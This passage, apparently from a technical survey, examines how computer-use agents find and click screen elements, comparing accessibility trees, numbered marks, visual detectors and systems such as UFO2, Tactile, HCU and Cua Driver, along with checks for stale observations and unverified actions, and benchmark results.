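Lu and colleagues found with OmniParser that numbered screenshots work much better when the model also receives descriptions of the boxes. Cao, Lei and colleagues (2024) found in *Spider2-V* that linking the picture and the text also matters. On a sample of data-science tasks, GPT-4o completed 12.6% with the accessibility tree alone, 11.4% with a plain screenshot added, and 15.6% when the tree and the screenshot used the same numbers. In the example of the two Delete buttons, matching numbers would let the model read a button's name in the text and see its row in the picture.

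*GUI-Primitives* (2026) has 994 questions in pairs that use the same screenshot but change the relation in the instruction, for example from the element left of Save to the one right of it. GPT-5 clicked the correct element 30% of the time when it had to give coordinates, and chose correctly 87% of the time when the researchers marked the two possible answers. OS-Atlas, a small model built for pointing, rose from 10% to 52%, but guessing between two marks would give 50%. The marked test measures how well a model chooses between candidates that have already been found, whereas a real agent has to find them itself and may face hundreds.

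The unmarked answers also show which descriptions are hard to follow. When a model clicked one of the two candidates, it chose the right one 82% to 90% of the time if the description distinguished them as left or right, above or below, nearest or farthest, or first or second in a list. The models did no better than chance if the distinction was inside or outside a panel, or visible or partly covered. "The upper Delete button" may therefore be a safer instruction than "the Delete button inside the Drafts panel".

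Marks still helped most of the models in *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark based on a cooperative bomb-defusal game. Gemini found the right control 83.9% of the time with marks and 68.6% with coordinates. The other models lost a larger share of their accuracy without marks, and some fell as low as 4.5%. Marks should help less as models learn to point, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ScreenSpot-Pro suggests that the strongest models may already need little help with aiming.

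*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers computers, phones and the web, discusses this trade-off in an appendix. It argues that marks can help a model that reasons well about separate, labelled regions, but that they also clutter the screen and can draw the model towards irrelevant marked regions. The appendix gives no scores for marked screens, so this is a judgement rather than a measured result. It recommends marks mainly as a diagnostic. An agent that fails a task on the plain screenshot but succeeds with marks probably had trouble finding the target, while one that fails both times may have a faulty plan. *OS-Omni* keeps results with and without marks separate because marks give the agent extra information.

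Shortlists have also become less necessary. Current models can easily read a filtered accessibility tree of 8,000 tokens, although a shorter one saves money. A harness that still uses a small model to trim the tree can avoid MindAct's fixed ceiling on accuracy by letting the main model retrieve the removed elements, as Vardanyan's does.

### Duplicate names and misread numbers

Identical names are common on real pages, which often repeat a button for every product, file or appointment. Zheng and colleagues show a page with several "Schedule" buttons that have identical HTML. Among such options, GPT-4V tended to choose the first one that seemed to fit. In the file-sharing example, a model that did this would delete the right file only because the draft happens to come first.

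A label can also share its name with the control it describes. In an example from *GUI-Perturbed*, a model told to click the "First Name" textbox clicked the words "First Name" above it. That model was predicting coordinates, but a model choosing from a list can make the same mistake. If the developer hasn't connected the label to the field, the list may contain the text "First Name" and a textbox with no name, so the text looks like the better match.

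Numbered marks avoid some of these problems but add their own. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong number. In 46 of them, it had found the right box but read the wrong label, often a neighbouring box's. Label placement and style made some difference. GPT-4V chose the right element 27.0% of the time with numbers at the bottom left of each box, 23.0% with numbers at the bottom centre, and 19.4% with single letters at the bottom left.

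A mark can also hide what it is meant to identify. A label 18 pixels wide and 16 high covers half of a 24-pixel-square calendar cell and may well hide the date. Vardanyan found that marks work well on pages with few controls, but that the labels on a date picker overlap so much that the model can't read them. A regular grid over the screenshot, which lets the model answer with a square such as "4x7", failed on the same dense layouts.

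### Long lists and invented references

A longer list contains more near matches, and the entries needed to distinguish them may be far apart. Spreadsheets are an extreme case. Takeshita and colleagues tested each of their rules for simplifying the accessibility tree separately and found that grouping elements by screen region worked best on spreadsheet tasks. They suggest that the group headings helped the model focus on the relevant controls instead of the cells.

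A model can also output a reference that isn't in the list. If the list ends at e9 and the model outputs e14, the harness can return an error and the model can try again. The mistake is more dangerous when the made-up number belongs to another element. If the model outputs "12" for an unmarked button, the harness may click whatever it has numbered 12. An old reference can do the same harm if the harness has renumbered the page since the model last read it.

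Asking the model to repeat the element's name along with its reference would catch many of these errors. If the model outputs "e12, Delete" and e12 is a Download button, the harness can block the click. This check can't distinguish between two buttons that are both called Delete unless the model also outputs the row.

### When the right element is missing

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a draft budget, but the detector misses the Delete button beside the draft and finds only the one beside the final version. The model has to answer with an element number, and the only Delete entry in the candidate list seems to fit. If the model picks it, the harness clicks that button and deletes the final budget. No error message appears, because the click worked and nothing in the list shows that a button is missing.

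The error came mostly from the agent assuming that an incomplete list contained the right element. If it had considered that the button might be missing, it could have scrolled, enlarged the screenshot or run the detector again.

Zheng and colleagues saw this happen with SeeAct. In the other 54 of their 100 errors, GPT-4V's target element had no mark. The model had instructions to answer "NA" in such cases and not to make up a number, but it wrongly reported a box around the element and gave a number anyway. These apparent selection errors therefore began as gaps in coverage.

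Newer models have the same tendency when they work from plain screenshots. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, gave agents instructions that the screen contradicted or didn't support, such as clicking the red button when every button was blue. GPT-5 correctly stopped in 1.1% of 874 cases. A prompt to check first whether the instruction was feasible raised this to 48.4%, and GPT-5's success on ordinary instructions stayed at 76.2%. The test counted only stopping as correct, so an agent that sensibly scrolled down to look for a red button would also have failed.

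Huang and colleagues describe cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned the conflict but its answer was still an ordinary action, such as a click. To correct this, they combined the feasibility prompt with a change to the model's internal activity. When the activity resembled the pattern they had recorded for impossible instructions, their software shifted it towards the pattern for stopping. Qwen3-VL-32B then stopped in 71.4% of the unsupported cases, up from 7.4%, and its score on ordinary instructions fell by only one point. The method works only with models whose internal activity developers can access.

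The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler check, from a system that turns video tutorials into training data for agents. Models that locate elements often rely on typical layouts, for example by reporting a position near the top right corner for a close button that isn't there. The system therefore prompts its model to state whether the target is present before giving a position. This first prompt is meant to find every plausible target. A second prompt, meant to reject doubtful ones, tells a model to look at the whole screen again and assume that the target is probably absent.

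A candidate list can include a "None" option for the same purpose, but GPT-3.5 overused it on Mind2Web. When the model picks "None", the agent should usually search for the missing element rather than end the task, because the element may be further down the page or inside a closed menu.

### Eight blind users and 1,258 commands

Closed menus caused many of the failures reported in *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, September 2026). Eight blind screen-reader users installed an agent named OLLA on their own Windows computers. Over three weeks, they gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, most often Word and Excel. At each step, GPT-5 received the command, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the recent history, and returned an action and the target's label, role and coordinates. OLLA carried out the action through UI Automation and gave the user audio feedback.

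Four annotators did each task themselves to establish the necessary steps, then judged the agent's attempts. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed at 13.2%. In the partly completed attempts, it carried out an average of 68% of the necessary steps before something went wrong. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models in newly opened programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5%, which was not significantly different statistically from GPT-5's result. The weakest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 37.9%.

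GPT-5 did not fully complete 597 commands. In 24.6% of these, it took an action that the screen didn't support, such as naming a control that wasn't there or giving coordinates that didn't match the intended element. When a user asked to protect a Word document with a password, the model looked for Protect Document under the Home tab, but it was under Review. OLLA's answer format allows such mistakes because the model writes the label and role itself instead of choosing a reference from a fixed list.

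In 21.4% of the unfinished commands, GPT-5 failed to find a control that it could reach only through a menu or dialog. It could set a document's margins to Narrow, which appears as soon as the Margins menu opens, but often failed to set custom margins, which requires opening another dialog and filling in several fields. In one case, the agent told the user that Word had no such option. When asked for a 15-by-15 table, agents stopped at the largest size in the visible grid and didn't open the dialog for bigger tables. The two percentages can't be added because the annotators could assign several causes to one attempt.

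Agents also chose a common option instead of the one the user requested, which happened in 11.4% of GPT-5's unfinished commands. When the user wanted custom margins, some agents chose Normal or Narrow, the nearest matches on the screen, where the custom option wasn't yet visible. But a missing option doesn't explain every case. When one user asked for a 3D pie chart, the agent chose the standard 2D version although both were visible.

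The success rate covers only the tasks participants were willing to give the agent. Some kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped asking for advanced formatting after repeated failures. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better on the same commands. A wrong choice is harder for these users to catch, since they can't glance at the screen to see which button the agent pressed. One participant told Kodandaram and colleagues, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

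## Combining accessibility data with vision, and checking each action

OLLA, the agent that the eight blind participants used, gave its model both a screenshot and an accessibility tree and left the model to match them. Other systems do more of this work in the harness. UFO2 merges the tree with a detector's boxes, Tactile ranks the sources, and Hybrid Computer Use (HCU) offers separate tools and lets the model choose between them. These systems also run checks around each action, because the screen may change before a click arrives and the application may not respond to the click.

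### Merging the tree with detected boxes

UFO2, a Microsoft agent for Windows, builds one candidate list from both sources. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UFO²*, give this procedure:

1. The harness asks UI Automation for the window's controls and keeps those that pass tests such as being visible and enabled.
2. It runs the detector OmniParser V2 on the screenshot.
3. It compares each detected box with the tree's controls, and discards the box if its intersection over union (IoU) with any of them exceeds 10%.
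4. It wraps each remaining box in an object that behaves like a UI Automation control, so the rest of the program can treat both kinds alike.
5. It marks all the candidates on the screenshot for the language model.

The low threshold removes duplicates well because a detector's box around a button, though rarely identical to the tree's box, almost always overlaps it by more than 10%. But many controls contain smaller ones, which the threshold can also remove. Suppose a 100-by-30-pixel browser tab contains a 20-by-20-pixel close icon. The icon covers 400 of the tab's 3,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 13% and UFO2 discards the icon's box. This is harmless if the tree lists the close button separately, but if it lists only the tab, the model has no close button to choose, and clicking the centre of the tab only switches to it.

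When a box lies entirely inside a control, the IoU is its area divided by the control's area. The rule therefore discards anything that fills more than a tenth of a listed control, whatever it does:

| Detected box | Control in the tree | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close icon, 20 × 20 | Tab, 100 × 30 | 13% | Discards a separate control |
| Drawn shape, 300 × 200 | Drawing area, 800 × 600 | 12.5% | Discards a separate target |
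| The word "Inbox", 30 × 16 | Folder row, 240 × 30 | 6.7% | Keeps a duplicate |
| Icon, 20 × 20 | Toolbar, 600 × 40 | 1.7% | Keeps a separate control |

A threshold of 50% would keep the close icon and the shape but allow more duplicates, because small boxes that are only a few pixels off can have an IoU below 30%. A harness could instead keep any box that lies well inside a larger control and list it as part of that control. The list given to the model would then show a tab containing a close icon, or a folder row containing the word "Inbox", and neither would be confusing.

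UFO2's rule also gives the accessibility tree priority whenever it disagrees with visual detection. Liu and colleagues found Windows trees that included hidden controls without indicating which layer was on top. If a custom-drawn pop-up covers such a control and the application still reports the control as visible, UFO2 can discard the detected box for the pop-up's button in favour of the hidden control.

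Filtering out disabled controls can also hide the fact that they are disabled. When Send is greyed out, the harness removes it from the tree's list in the first step. The detector may then find the button, and because no tree control overlaps it any more, the harness adds Send back to the list without marking it as disabled.

### How much a second source can add

Suppose the tree contains a share *a* of the elements that an agent needs, and the detector finds a share *b*. If their misses are independent, the merged list lacks only the elements that both miss:

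combined coverage = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With a tree at 0.90 and a detector at 0.85, this gives 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.985.

But a merged list is longer and may contain duplicates and badly described icons, so the model may choose from it less accurately. If the model picks the right element 95% of the time from the tree alone, it reaches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of its targets. Merging improves on that only if the model's selection accuracy with the merged list is above 0.855 ÷ 0.985, or about 87%.

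Merging can add at most the 8.5% of targets that the tree lacked, while the extra candidates can cause the model to make mistakes on the 90% that the tree already had. If accuracy on the tree's elements falls from 95% to 93%, merging breaks even when the model gets 21% of the added targets right. If it falls to 90%, the model must get 53% of them right. At 85%, merging lowers overall accuracy even if the model gets every added target right.

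The assumption that the two sources fail independently is also doubtful. Neither can find an option in a menu that the program hasn't built yet, or a row of a virtualised list that is still off the screen. OmniParser's training labels came from web code, so the model may miss the same undeclared controls that the accessibility tree omits. Both sources are also weak on small custom controls.

The dependence sometimes helps, as when a program draws large, clear buttons on a canvas. Its accessibility tree may contain nothing useful, but a detector could find nearly all the buttons.

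What matters is the share *r* of the tree's missing elements that the detector finds. The combined coverage is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, and with the same tree and the same 95% selection accuracy as before:

| Missing elements the detector finds | Combined coverage | Selection accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (independent misses) | 98.5% | 87% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 90% |
| 20% | 92.0% | 93% |

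A developer has to measure *r* on the elements that the tree omits, rather than infer it from the detector's overall recall. The measurement also has to come after the harness removes duplicates, because a close icon that the detector finds but the harness discards is still missing from the list.

### Ranking the sources

*Tactile* describes a tool that takes its target from the accessibility tree when it can, then from text it recognises on the screen, and uses raw vision only when neither gives a reliable target.

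The agent first requests the application's state. Tactile reads the accessibility tree and, depending on the mode, runs text recognition and adds parts of the screenshot. It then matches evidence that refers to the same element. If the recognised word "Send" overlaps an unnamed button in the tree, the word can become that button's label. Text inside a canvas has no matching element in the tree, so it becomes a separate candidate with a position but no state or supported actions.

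Tactile records the source of each candidate. When the model chooses an accessibility-tree control that supports "press", Tactile can perform that semantic action. When the model chooses a line of recognised text, Tactile clicks the centre of the text. The model can also consider the source when choosing, since a word on the screen might be a button or just a heading.

Tactile sorts the candidates by properties such as whether they are visible and enabled, how good their names are and how relevant they are to the task. It needs to shorten the list because some windows contain a lot of elements. In a recorded task in the meeting program Zoom, Tactile kept 52 candidates from the opening window, but later snapshots contained 412 elements with the scheduling dialog open and 468 with the date picker open. Reading the tree took 0.24 to 0.85 seconds.

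An agent has to go further down the ranking for some parts of a program than for others. In the video editor CapCut, the accessibility tree covers menus, export dialogs and some buttons, but the timeline, previews and trim handles require vision. In the messaging app WeChat, the tree includes some navigation controls, but reading the conversation often requires text recognition.

Tactile saves the full observation, the chosen candidate, the action and the result outside the model's input, so a developer can find out why a step failed. The target may have been missing from every source, or Tactile may have found it and filtered it out. The model may have chosen the wrong candidate, or it may have chosen the right one but the action was unsuitable. Each fault needs a different repair, and a developer couldn't tell which one occurred from a list of mouse positions.

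### Letting the model choose

In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, add two desktop tools to an agent that can already run code and edit files. One reads the accessibility tree and performs actions on its elements. The other takes screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard input. Their system, HCU, lets the model choose a tool at each step instead of building a combined list or imposing a fixed order. The model can inspect the screen with one tool and act with another.

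In a recorded GIMP task, GPT-5.4 typed "Square" into a field through the accessibility tool, but the updated tree didn't show the new value. The model took a screenshot, which showed the word in the field, and then pressed OK through the tree. A merged candidate list would not have helped, because the model had already found the field and needed to check its contents.

Code is a third way to do the work, and sometimes the best. If a spreadsheet is closed, a short program can change a thousand cells exactly. If it is open in LibreOffice, the program's changes may be lost, because LibreOffice holds its own copy and will overwrite the file at the next save. HCU's instructions to the model therefore recommend code for closed files, the application's own controls for open documents, and the screen for canvases and dragging. If one targeted search of the accessibility tree fails to find a visible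 control, the model should use the screen for it.

Models given the same tools used them very differently. GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tool for 80% of its calls to HCU's two desktop tools, Grok 4.7 for 68% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen tool for 94%. It also switched tools after only one of 55 errors, while the other three switched after 25% to 37% of theirs. So HCU's flexibility helps only if the model recognises when to use it. A fixed ranking such as Tactile's depends less on the model's habits.

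More tools also give an agent more ways to make a mistake. When GPT-5.4 had no written guidance, HCU rejected 17.4% of its desktop calls because their arguments had the wrong form. The rate fell to 1.4% when the model had a page of instructions that Wang and colleagues distilled from earlier failures.

Cua Driver, open-source software from Cua that gives agents control of a desktop, falls between these designs. By default, one request returns both a window's tree and its screenshot. The agent chooses how to address the target, and Cua recommends trying a semantic action on a tree element first, then clicking a position in the screenshot if that fails. For web pages, the agent can switch to browser tools.

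Cua Driver normally does this in the background, without moving the user's pointer or bringing the window to the front. Some games and drawing programs ignore background input, so Cua Driver brings the window forward as a last resort. HCU instead prioritizes completing the action and takes over the keyboard focus when necessary.

When neither the accessibility tree nor the page contains the target, an optional extension to Cua Driver runs OmniParser's detector and a text recogniser on the screenshot. Without a graphics processor, this takes 2 to 2.5 seconds on macOS and 8 to 9 seconds on Windows, so it makes sense to run it only when the tree and the page fail.

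### When the observation is out of date

All of these designs give the model a description of the screen at one moment, and the model may take several seconds to answer. By then the screen may have changed because a slow page finished loading, a notification appeared, or the user moved a window. Often the agent's own actions change the screen. Pressing a button through the accessibility tree can open a dialog over the position the model chose from an earlier screenshot, and a mouse click can cause an application to rebuild the control that a tree reference pointed to.

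Systems that run several actions from one model response are particularly exposed to interface changes between actions. Before each action, UFO2 checks through Windows whether the control is still enabled and visible. In an example from Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the model planned to click Paste, Quick Style and Grid Filled in an Office program. After the second click, the layout changed and Grid Filled was no longer there, so UFO2 stopped and requested a new plan from the model. This check works only for controls from the accessibility tree, because a box from the visual detector has no Windows control behind it and therefore no live state to query.

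An enabled, visible control may still be the wrong one. When a list reorders itself, a Delete button in the same position and with the same name can belong to a different file. HCU therefore runs a check on identity before each accessibility action:

1. It looks up the model's reference among the live elements.
2. It checks that the reference leads to one element, and that this is the element the model saw.
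3. It checks that the element can perform the requested action.
4. If any check fails, it sends no input, and gives the model fresh information or asks it to look again.

HCU doesn't substitute another element with the same name, since that would bring back the problem of the two Delete buttons.

A mouse action given as coordinates has no element to look up, so HCU checks the arrangement of windows instead. It compares the current desktop with the one in the last screenshot, including its size, the visible windows, their stacking order, the active window and the window under the chosen point. If anything differs, HCU blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. In a recorded LibreOffice Writer task, it rejected a batch of mouse actions this way, and the model then sent seven actions with corrected coordinates.

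This layout check compares only the windows, so it misses changes inside them. If a banner loads at the top of a web page and pushes Send down by 40 pixels, the windows don't move and the click goes ahead. A quick comparison of the pixels around the target would catch this. Thota's lookup of the element under the point would also catch it where the accessibility data is good.

Cua Driver is stricter about old information, even if nothing on the screen has moved. Each new reading of a window replaces the previous one, and the driver refuses references from the old reading. If an application has several windows and the agent doesn't specify one, the driver returns the possible windows instead of acting, as Cua's *All tools* explains. To click on a region that the optional detector found, the agent must name the screenshot the region came from. The driver accepts each screenshot for only one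 such action and refuses it after 60 seconds. This prevents clicks based on expired screenshots, but the agent often has to look again at a screen that hasn't changed.

How often such checks matter depends on the setting. In 1,083 runs of OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4, 88 of HCU's 10,783 desktop calls ended in an error about stale information, or about one error for every 12 runs. Those runs used isolated computers that nobody else was using. Such errors are probably more common on a real desktop, where messages arrive and the user moves things. UFO2 reduces this risk by working in a separate Windows session, which appears as a small desktop inside a window and has its own mouse and keyboard input.

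A check before an action can't remove the risk entirely, because the screen can still change in the few milliseconds between the check and the click. That gap is much shorter than the seconds a model takes to choose an action. The identity check also covers only the element being clicked, so if an email's recipient changes while the Send button stays the same, the check will still pass.

### A sent click is not a changed state

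Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, observe that agents often issue the next action without checking that the last one worked. Network delays, slow rendering and interruptions then cause failures that go unnoticed, or lead the agent to repeat the same useless action.

The harness may be partly responsible if it reports "success" after a click, because it can usually confirm only that the operating system accepted the input. On Linux, the accessibility interface reports that it invoked an action, not whether the intended change followed. Cua states the principle as "A delivered event is not an applied change". The button may have been disabled, the application may have been busy, or the click may have opened a warning.

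HCU reports what it can see after an action. It compares the new tree with the last one it gave the model and returns the differences, with a line for each target and another for any windows that opened or closed. For an email without a subject, an invented report in the same style might look like this:

```
effect: r1 button "Send" no visible change
windows: opened w2 "Send without a subject?" (dialog, focused)
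```

The click worked, but the message hasn't been sent. The model can deal with the dialog immediately, without another observation, because the report arrives with the result of the click.

The model can also build checks into a batch. To export a file, it might send HCU a batch that clicks Export, waits for the Export window, types a name, presses Enter and waits for the window to disappear. If the window never opens, HCU stops before typing the name into whatever is underneath. It reports how many steps it completed, so the model doesn't have to repeat the whole batch.

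Accessibility data can be wrong even after an action. Cua's *Capture and Dispatch Modalities* explains that programs built with Electron, a toolkit for making desktop applications from web technology, may report a new value for a field when the text never reached it on the screen. Web pages can do something similar. A harness that relied on the reported value would confirm a change that had not happened.

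Cua Driver therefore reports an effect as "confirmed" only when it can read the new state back from a part of the interface whose data it treats as reliable, such as a browser's address bar. For text in a web page, it returns "unverifiable" and recommends using the browser tools. For an action that probably did nothing, it returns "suspected_noop". It never confirms clicks by position automatically, so the agent has to look at the screenshot. Cua added more explicit unverified results in June 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

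When HCU can't verify an action's result, it reports whether the input definitely wasn't sent or may have arrived. The model can safely try again if nothing was sent, but if the input may have arrived, another click could send a second email or place a second order. If a request to the operating system may still be waiting to run, HCU stops controlling the desktop and doesn't replay the batch.

A visible change doesn't prove that the task is finished. The agent may tick a checkbox in a settings window and then close the window without pressing Apply. HCU's instructions call for a check that suits the result, such as opening and reading a saved file, rereading a setting, or reloading a web page to look for the new record. Cua's *Verify a desktop action* gives developers a similar example. An agent types a unique value into a test page, and the program then checks through a separate connection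 that the page received it, so the answer doesn't depend on the driver's own report.

*Tactile* notes that some applications give no reliable sign of whether an action succeeded, failed or is still in progress. In those cases, Tactile records that the evidence of the outcome was weak. For risky actions with effects outside the computer, such as sending a message, it separates finding the target, preparing the draft, checking it and submitting it, so the agent can correct a mistake before submitting.

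### What commercial agents document

Commercial developers describe their agents' inputs in less detail than the research projects do. Anthropic's desktop tool works from screenshots, and Thota classifies OpenAI's earlier Operator agent as screenshot-based too.

OpenAI's Codex, which can operate Mac applications, appears to combine screen images with accessibility data. OpenAI asks users for Screen Recording permission so that Codex can see the application, and for Accessibility permission so that it can click, type and navigate. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* reports that Codex loads the contents and hierarchy of a window into the model's input, and that users can watch GPT-5.4 reason about reading the "accessibility tree". The Accessibility permission alone doesn't prove that Codex reads the tree, because macOS also requires it for programs that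 only simulate mouse clicks.

Like HCU, OpenAI recommends avoiding the interface when an application has a plugin or another structured connection, especially for reading data and for repeated operations. OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the new model and harness together completed Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in Codex. It doesn't report how much the agent relies on the accessibility tree and how much on screenshots, so outsiders can't tell which source accounts for the speedup.

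Nous Research built the desktop control in Hermes Agent, its open agent, on Cua Driver. By default, the model receives a screenshot and a numbered list of elements, but Hermes doesn't draw the numbers on the screenshot. Nous Research advises selecting elements by number rather than by coordinates, because many models are reliable only with numbers. It also tells agents to capture the screen again after every action that changes something, and offers an option to return the new capture with the result of a click.

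## What happens when the approaches are run on the same tasks

In 2024, an agent's results depended heavily on how it received the screen. OSWorld tested several models on the same 369 tasks, with at most 15 steps per task, and changed only the input. In the first column below, the text-only GPT-4 received the accessibility tree alone, and GPT-4V received the other inputs.

| Input | GPT-4 and GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
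|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 12.2% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Screenshot | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Tree and screenshot | 12.2% | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Set-of-marks | 11.8% | 4.6% | 7.8% |

GPT-4o completed about 42 tasks with the accessibility tree and 19 with screenshots, and giving it both was no better than the tree alone. Set-of-marks input, which labels elements with numbered boxes, was GPT-4o's worst setting but Gemini's best. The developers suspected that marking hundreds of spreadsheet cells added more noise than help, and that some tasks needed a position inside an element, which a model can't specify with a box number. These models failed most of the tasks with every type of input, so the comparison rests on a few dozen tasks.

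Windows Agent Arena measured the effect of giving its agent, Navi, the Windows accessibility tree. In every test, Navi also had some way of detecting elements in the screenshot.

| Navi's detection tools | GPT-4V, no tree | GPT-4V, with tree | GPT-4o, no tree | GPT-4o, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract and Grounding DINO | 8.6% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Proprietary tools | 11.3% | 13.1% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
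| OmniParser | 12.5% | 19.5% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The tree helped in five of the six pairs, and the one loss amounts to about one task out of 154. However, reading the tree took from a few seconds to several minutes on complex screens. Navi's results don't include a run with the tree alone, so they can't show what a detector adds to a tree. The version with Tesseract and Grounding DINO also read the browser's DOM in both settings, so even its "no tree" runs had some structured data.

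### Adding a detector to the tree

A year later, a Microsoft team ran the missing comparison with its Windows agent (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *UFO2*). The researchers first read through every failed run of a basic version that used GPT-4o and only the accessibility tree, and assigned each failure one cause: a bad plan, a badly executed step, or a control the agent needed but couldn't detect. On Windows Agent Arena, undetected controls caused more than 62% of the failures. The researchers attributed much of this to programs such as LibreOffice that support Windows accessibility poorly. On OSWorld-W, a set of 49 Windows tasks that mostly use Microsoft's own Office programs, planning errors were more common.

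They then ran the agent with the tree, with OmniParser V2, and with UFO2's merged list of both.

| Source of elements | Windows Agent Arena, GPT-4o | Windows Agent Arena, o1 | OSWorld-W, GPT-4o | OSWorld-W, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 23.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 24.5% |
| Detector | 26.6% | 20.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Both | 26.6% | 27.9% | 22.4% | 28.6% |

The merged list never did worse than the accessibility tree or the visual detector alone, but its advantage was small. With GPT-4o on Windows Agent Arena, the agent completed 36 tasks using the tree alone and about 41 using either the merged list or the detector alone. With o1, the detector alone did worse than the tree. On OSWorld-W, each task is worth two percentage points, so the tree's lead over the detector is four or five tasks.

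Zhang, Huang and colleagues also took the tasks that the tree-only agent failed because a control went undetected, and calculated the share that another version completed. On Windows Agent Arena, this recovery ratio was 7.0% for the detector and 9.9% for the merged list, with either model. On OSWorld-W, the detector recovered none, while the merged list recovered 12.5% with GPT-4o and 25.0% with o1. Those last two figures would fit just one and two tasks out of eight.

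Undetected controls caused most of the failures on Windows Agent Arena, but adding a detector fixed only about a tenth of them. The detector may have missed the same controls as the accessibility tree, or UFO2 may have discarded its boxes as duplicates. Many of the tasks probably had a second obstacle too. A tally that lists one cause per failure doesn't show how many tasks would succeed without that cause. In LibreOffice, for example, the basic agent completed 2.3% of the benchmark's office tasks, and the full UFO2 system, with the detector and other improvements, completed only 4.7%.

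The agent also failed some tasks with the merged list that it had completed with the tree. With GPT-4o on Windows Agent Arena, merging let it complete about seven tasks it had failed because of undetected controls, but the total rose by only five, so it must have lost at least two others. On OSWorld-W, merging fixed one such failure and the total didn't change. Some of this may be chance, since agents behave differently from run to run.

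The tree-only agent's 22.4% on OSWorld-W in the table above seems to come from runs where it could call ready-made commands for Word, Excel and PowerPoint as well as use the graphical interface. Elsewhere in the paper, the same agent with GPT-4o scores 22.4% with those commands and 16.3% with the graphical interface alone. If the detector's runs did not have the commands, the fair comparison would be 16.3% against 14.3%, a difference of one task.

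Changes unrelated to finding elements mattered about as much. Giving the tree-only agent help documents raised its score on Windows Agent Arena with GPT-4o from 23.4% to 26.6%, though the researchers had written those documents for the benchmark's tasks. The score of OpenAI's screenshot-based Operator rose from 20.8% to 26.0% when UFO2's planner divided the work into smaller jobs for it and showed it one window instead of the whole desktop.

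### Adding screenshots to the tree on Android

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, tested the opposite on phones by adding screenshots to accessibility data. Their benchmark, DailyDroid, has 75 everyday tasks in 25 Android apps, including Maps, Spotify, Reddit and Instagram. GPT-4o and o4-mini each attempted every task twice, once with a text version of the accessibility tree and once with the same text plus a screenshot, for 300 runs in all.

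| | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, with screenshots | o4-mini, text | o4-mini, with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20 (26.7%) | 24 (32.0%) | 22 (29.3%) | 25 (33.3%) |
| Average steps | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Average model cost | $0.095 | $2.46 | $0.008 | $0.19 |

The figures for steps and cost include only successful runs. With screenshots, one model completed four more tasks and the other completed three more, at about 25 times the cost. Screenshots helped most when the text left out something visible. For example, the text-only agent couldn't find the hang-up button when asked to make a phone call and hang up, but the button is an obvious red icon in the screenshot.

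But the largest group of failures was the same with and without screenshots. In 25 of GPT-4o's 75 runs in each setting, and 23 of o4-mini's, the harness, AutoTask, could not retrieve the app's interface and the run ended early. AutoTask can act only on elements in the tree. Zhang and colleagues describe runs in which the model worked out the right next step from the screenshot but had no element to use. Google Play Books, for example, didn't expose its search bar, so the agent couldn't search. DailyDroid therefore measures how much a screenshot helps an agent choose from an incomplete tree. An agent that could tap a position in the screenshot might have completed some of these tasks, but the researchers didn't test one.

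The cost ratio probably doesn't apply to other agents. At the study's GPT-4o price of $2.50 per million input tokens, $2.46 would buy nearly a million tokens for a run of about six steps. A screenshot normally takes one or two thousand tokens, so much of the extra cost must have come from how this harness sent images or repeated requests.

The success rates are also rough. Each agent had one attempt per task and at most ten steps, and ten of o4-mini's runs hit that limit. The researchers used an older version of Android because the accessibility service couldn't read the details of most system apps on a newer emulator. A harness that depends on the tree might do better or worse on a current phone.

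### Removing one source at a time

In the most careful recent test, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time from HCU, which lets the model choose between an accessibility tool, a screen tool and code. GPT-5.4 attempted 361 OSWorld tasks three times in each configuration, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Configuration | Score | Steps per task | Time per task | Relative cost |
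|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HCU | 65.6% | 28.6 | 351 s | 100% |
| Without the screen tool | 66.1% | 32.2 | 352 s | 97% |
| Without the accessibility tool | 62.8% | 33.3 | 402 s | 112% |
| Without the written guidance | 64.0% | 33.5 | 386 s | 102% |

Removing the accessibility tool lowered the score by 2.8 points, or about ten tasks. The drop is probably real, because the worst of the three full-system runs (64.95%) still scored higher than the best run without the tool (63.53%). Without the screen tool, the model needed 12% more steps, but its score did not clearly change. Those three runs ranged from 64.7% to 67.9%, with two slightly below the full system and one well above. The cost per task is less certain, because the paper gives both $2.52 and $0.50, approximately, for what appear to be the same runs.

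Every configuration also gave GPT-5.4 a command line and tools for editing files, so these results don't show that it can do without pictures. For example, an agent asked to make the headings in a LibreOffice document bold can write a short program that edits the file, without using the tree or a screenshot. OSWorld's scoring script checks the saved document, so it will pass the work. GPT-5.4 often worked this way. With the full system, it averaged 25 tool calls per task, 15 of which were shell commands. It used the screen tool on only 189 tasks.

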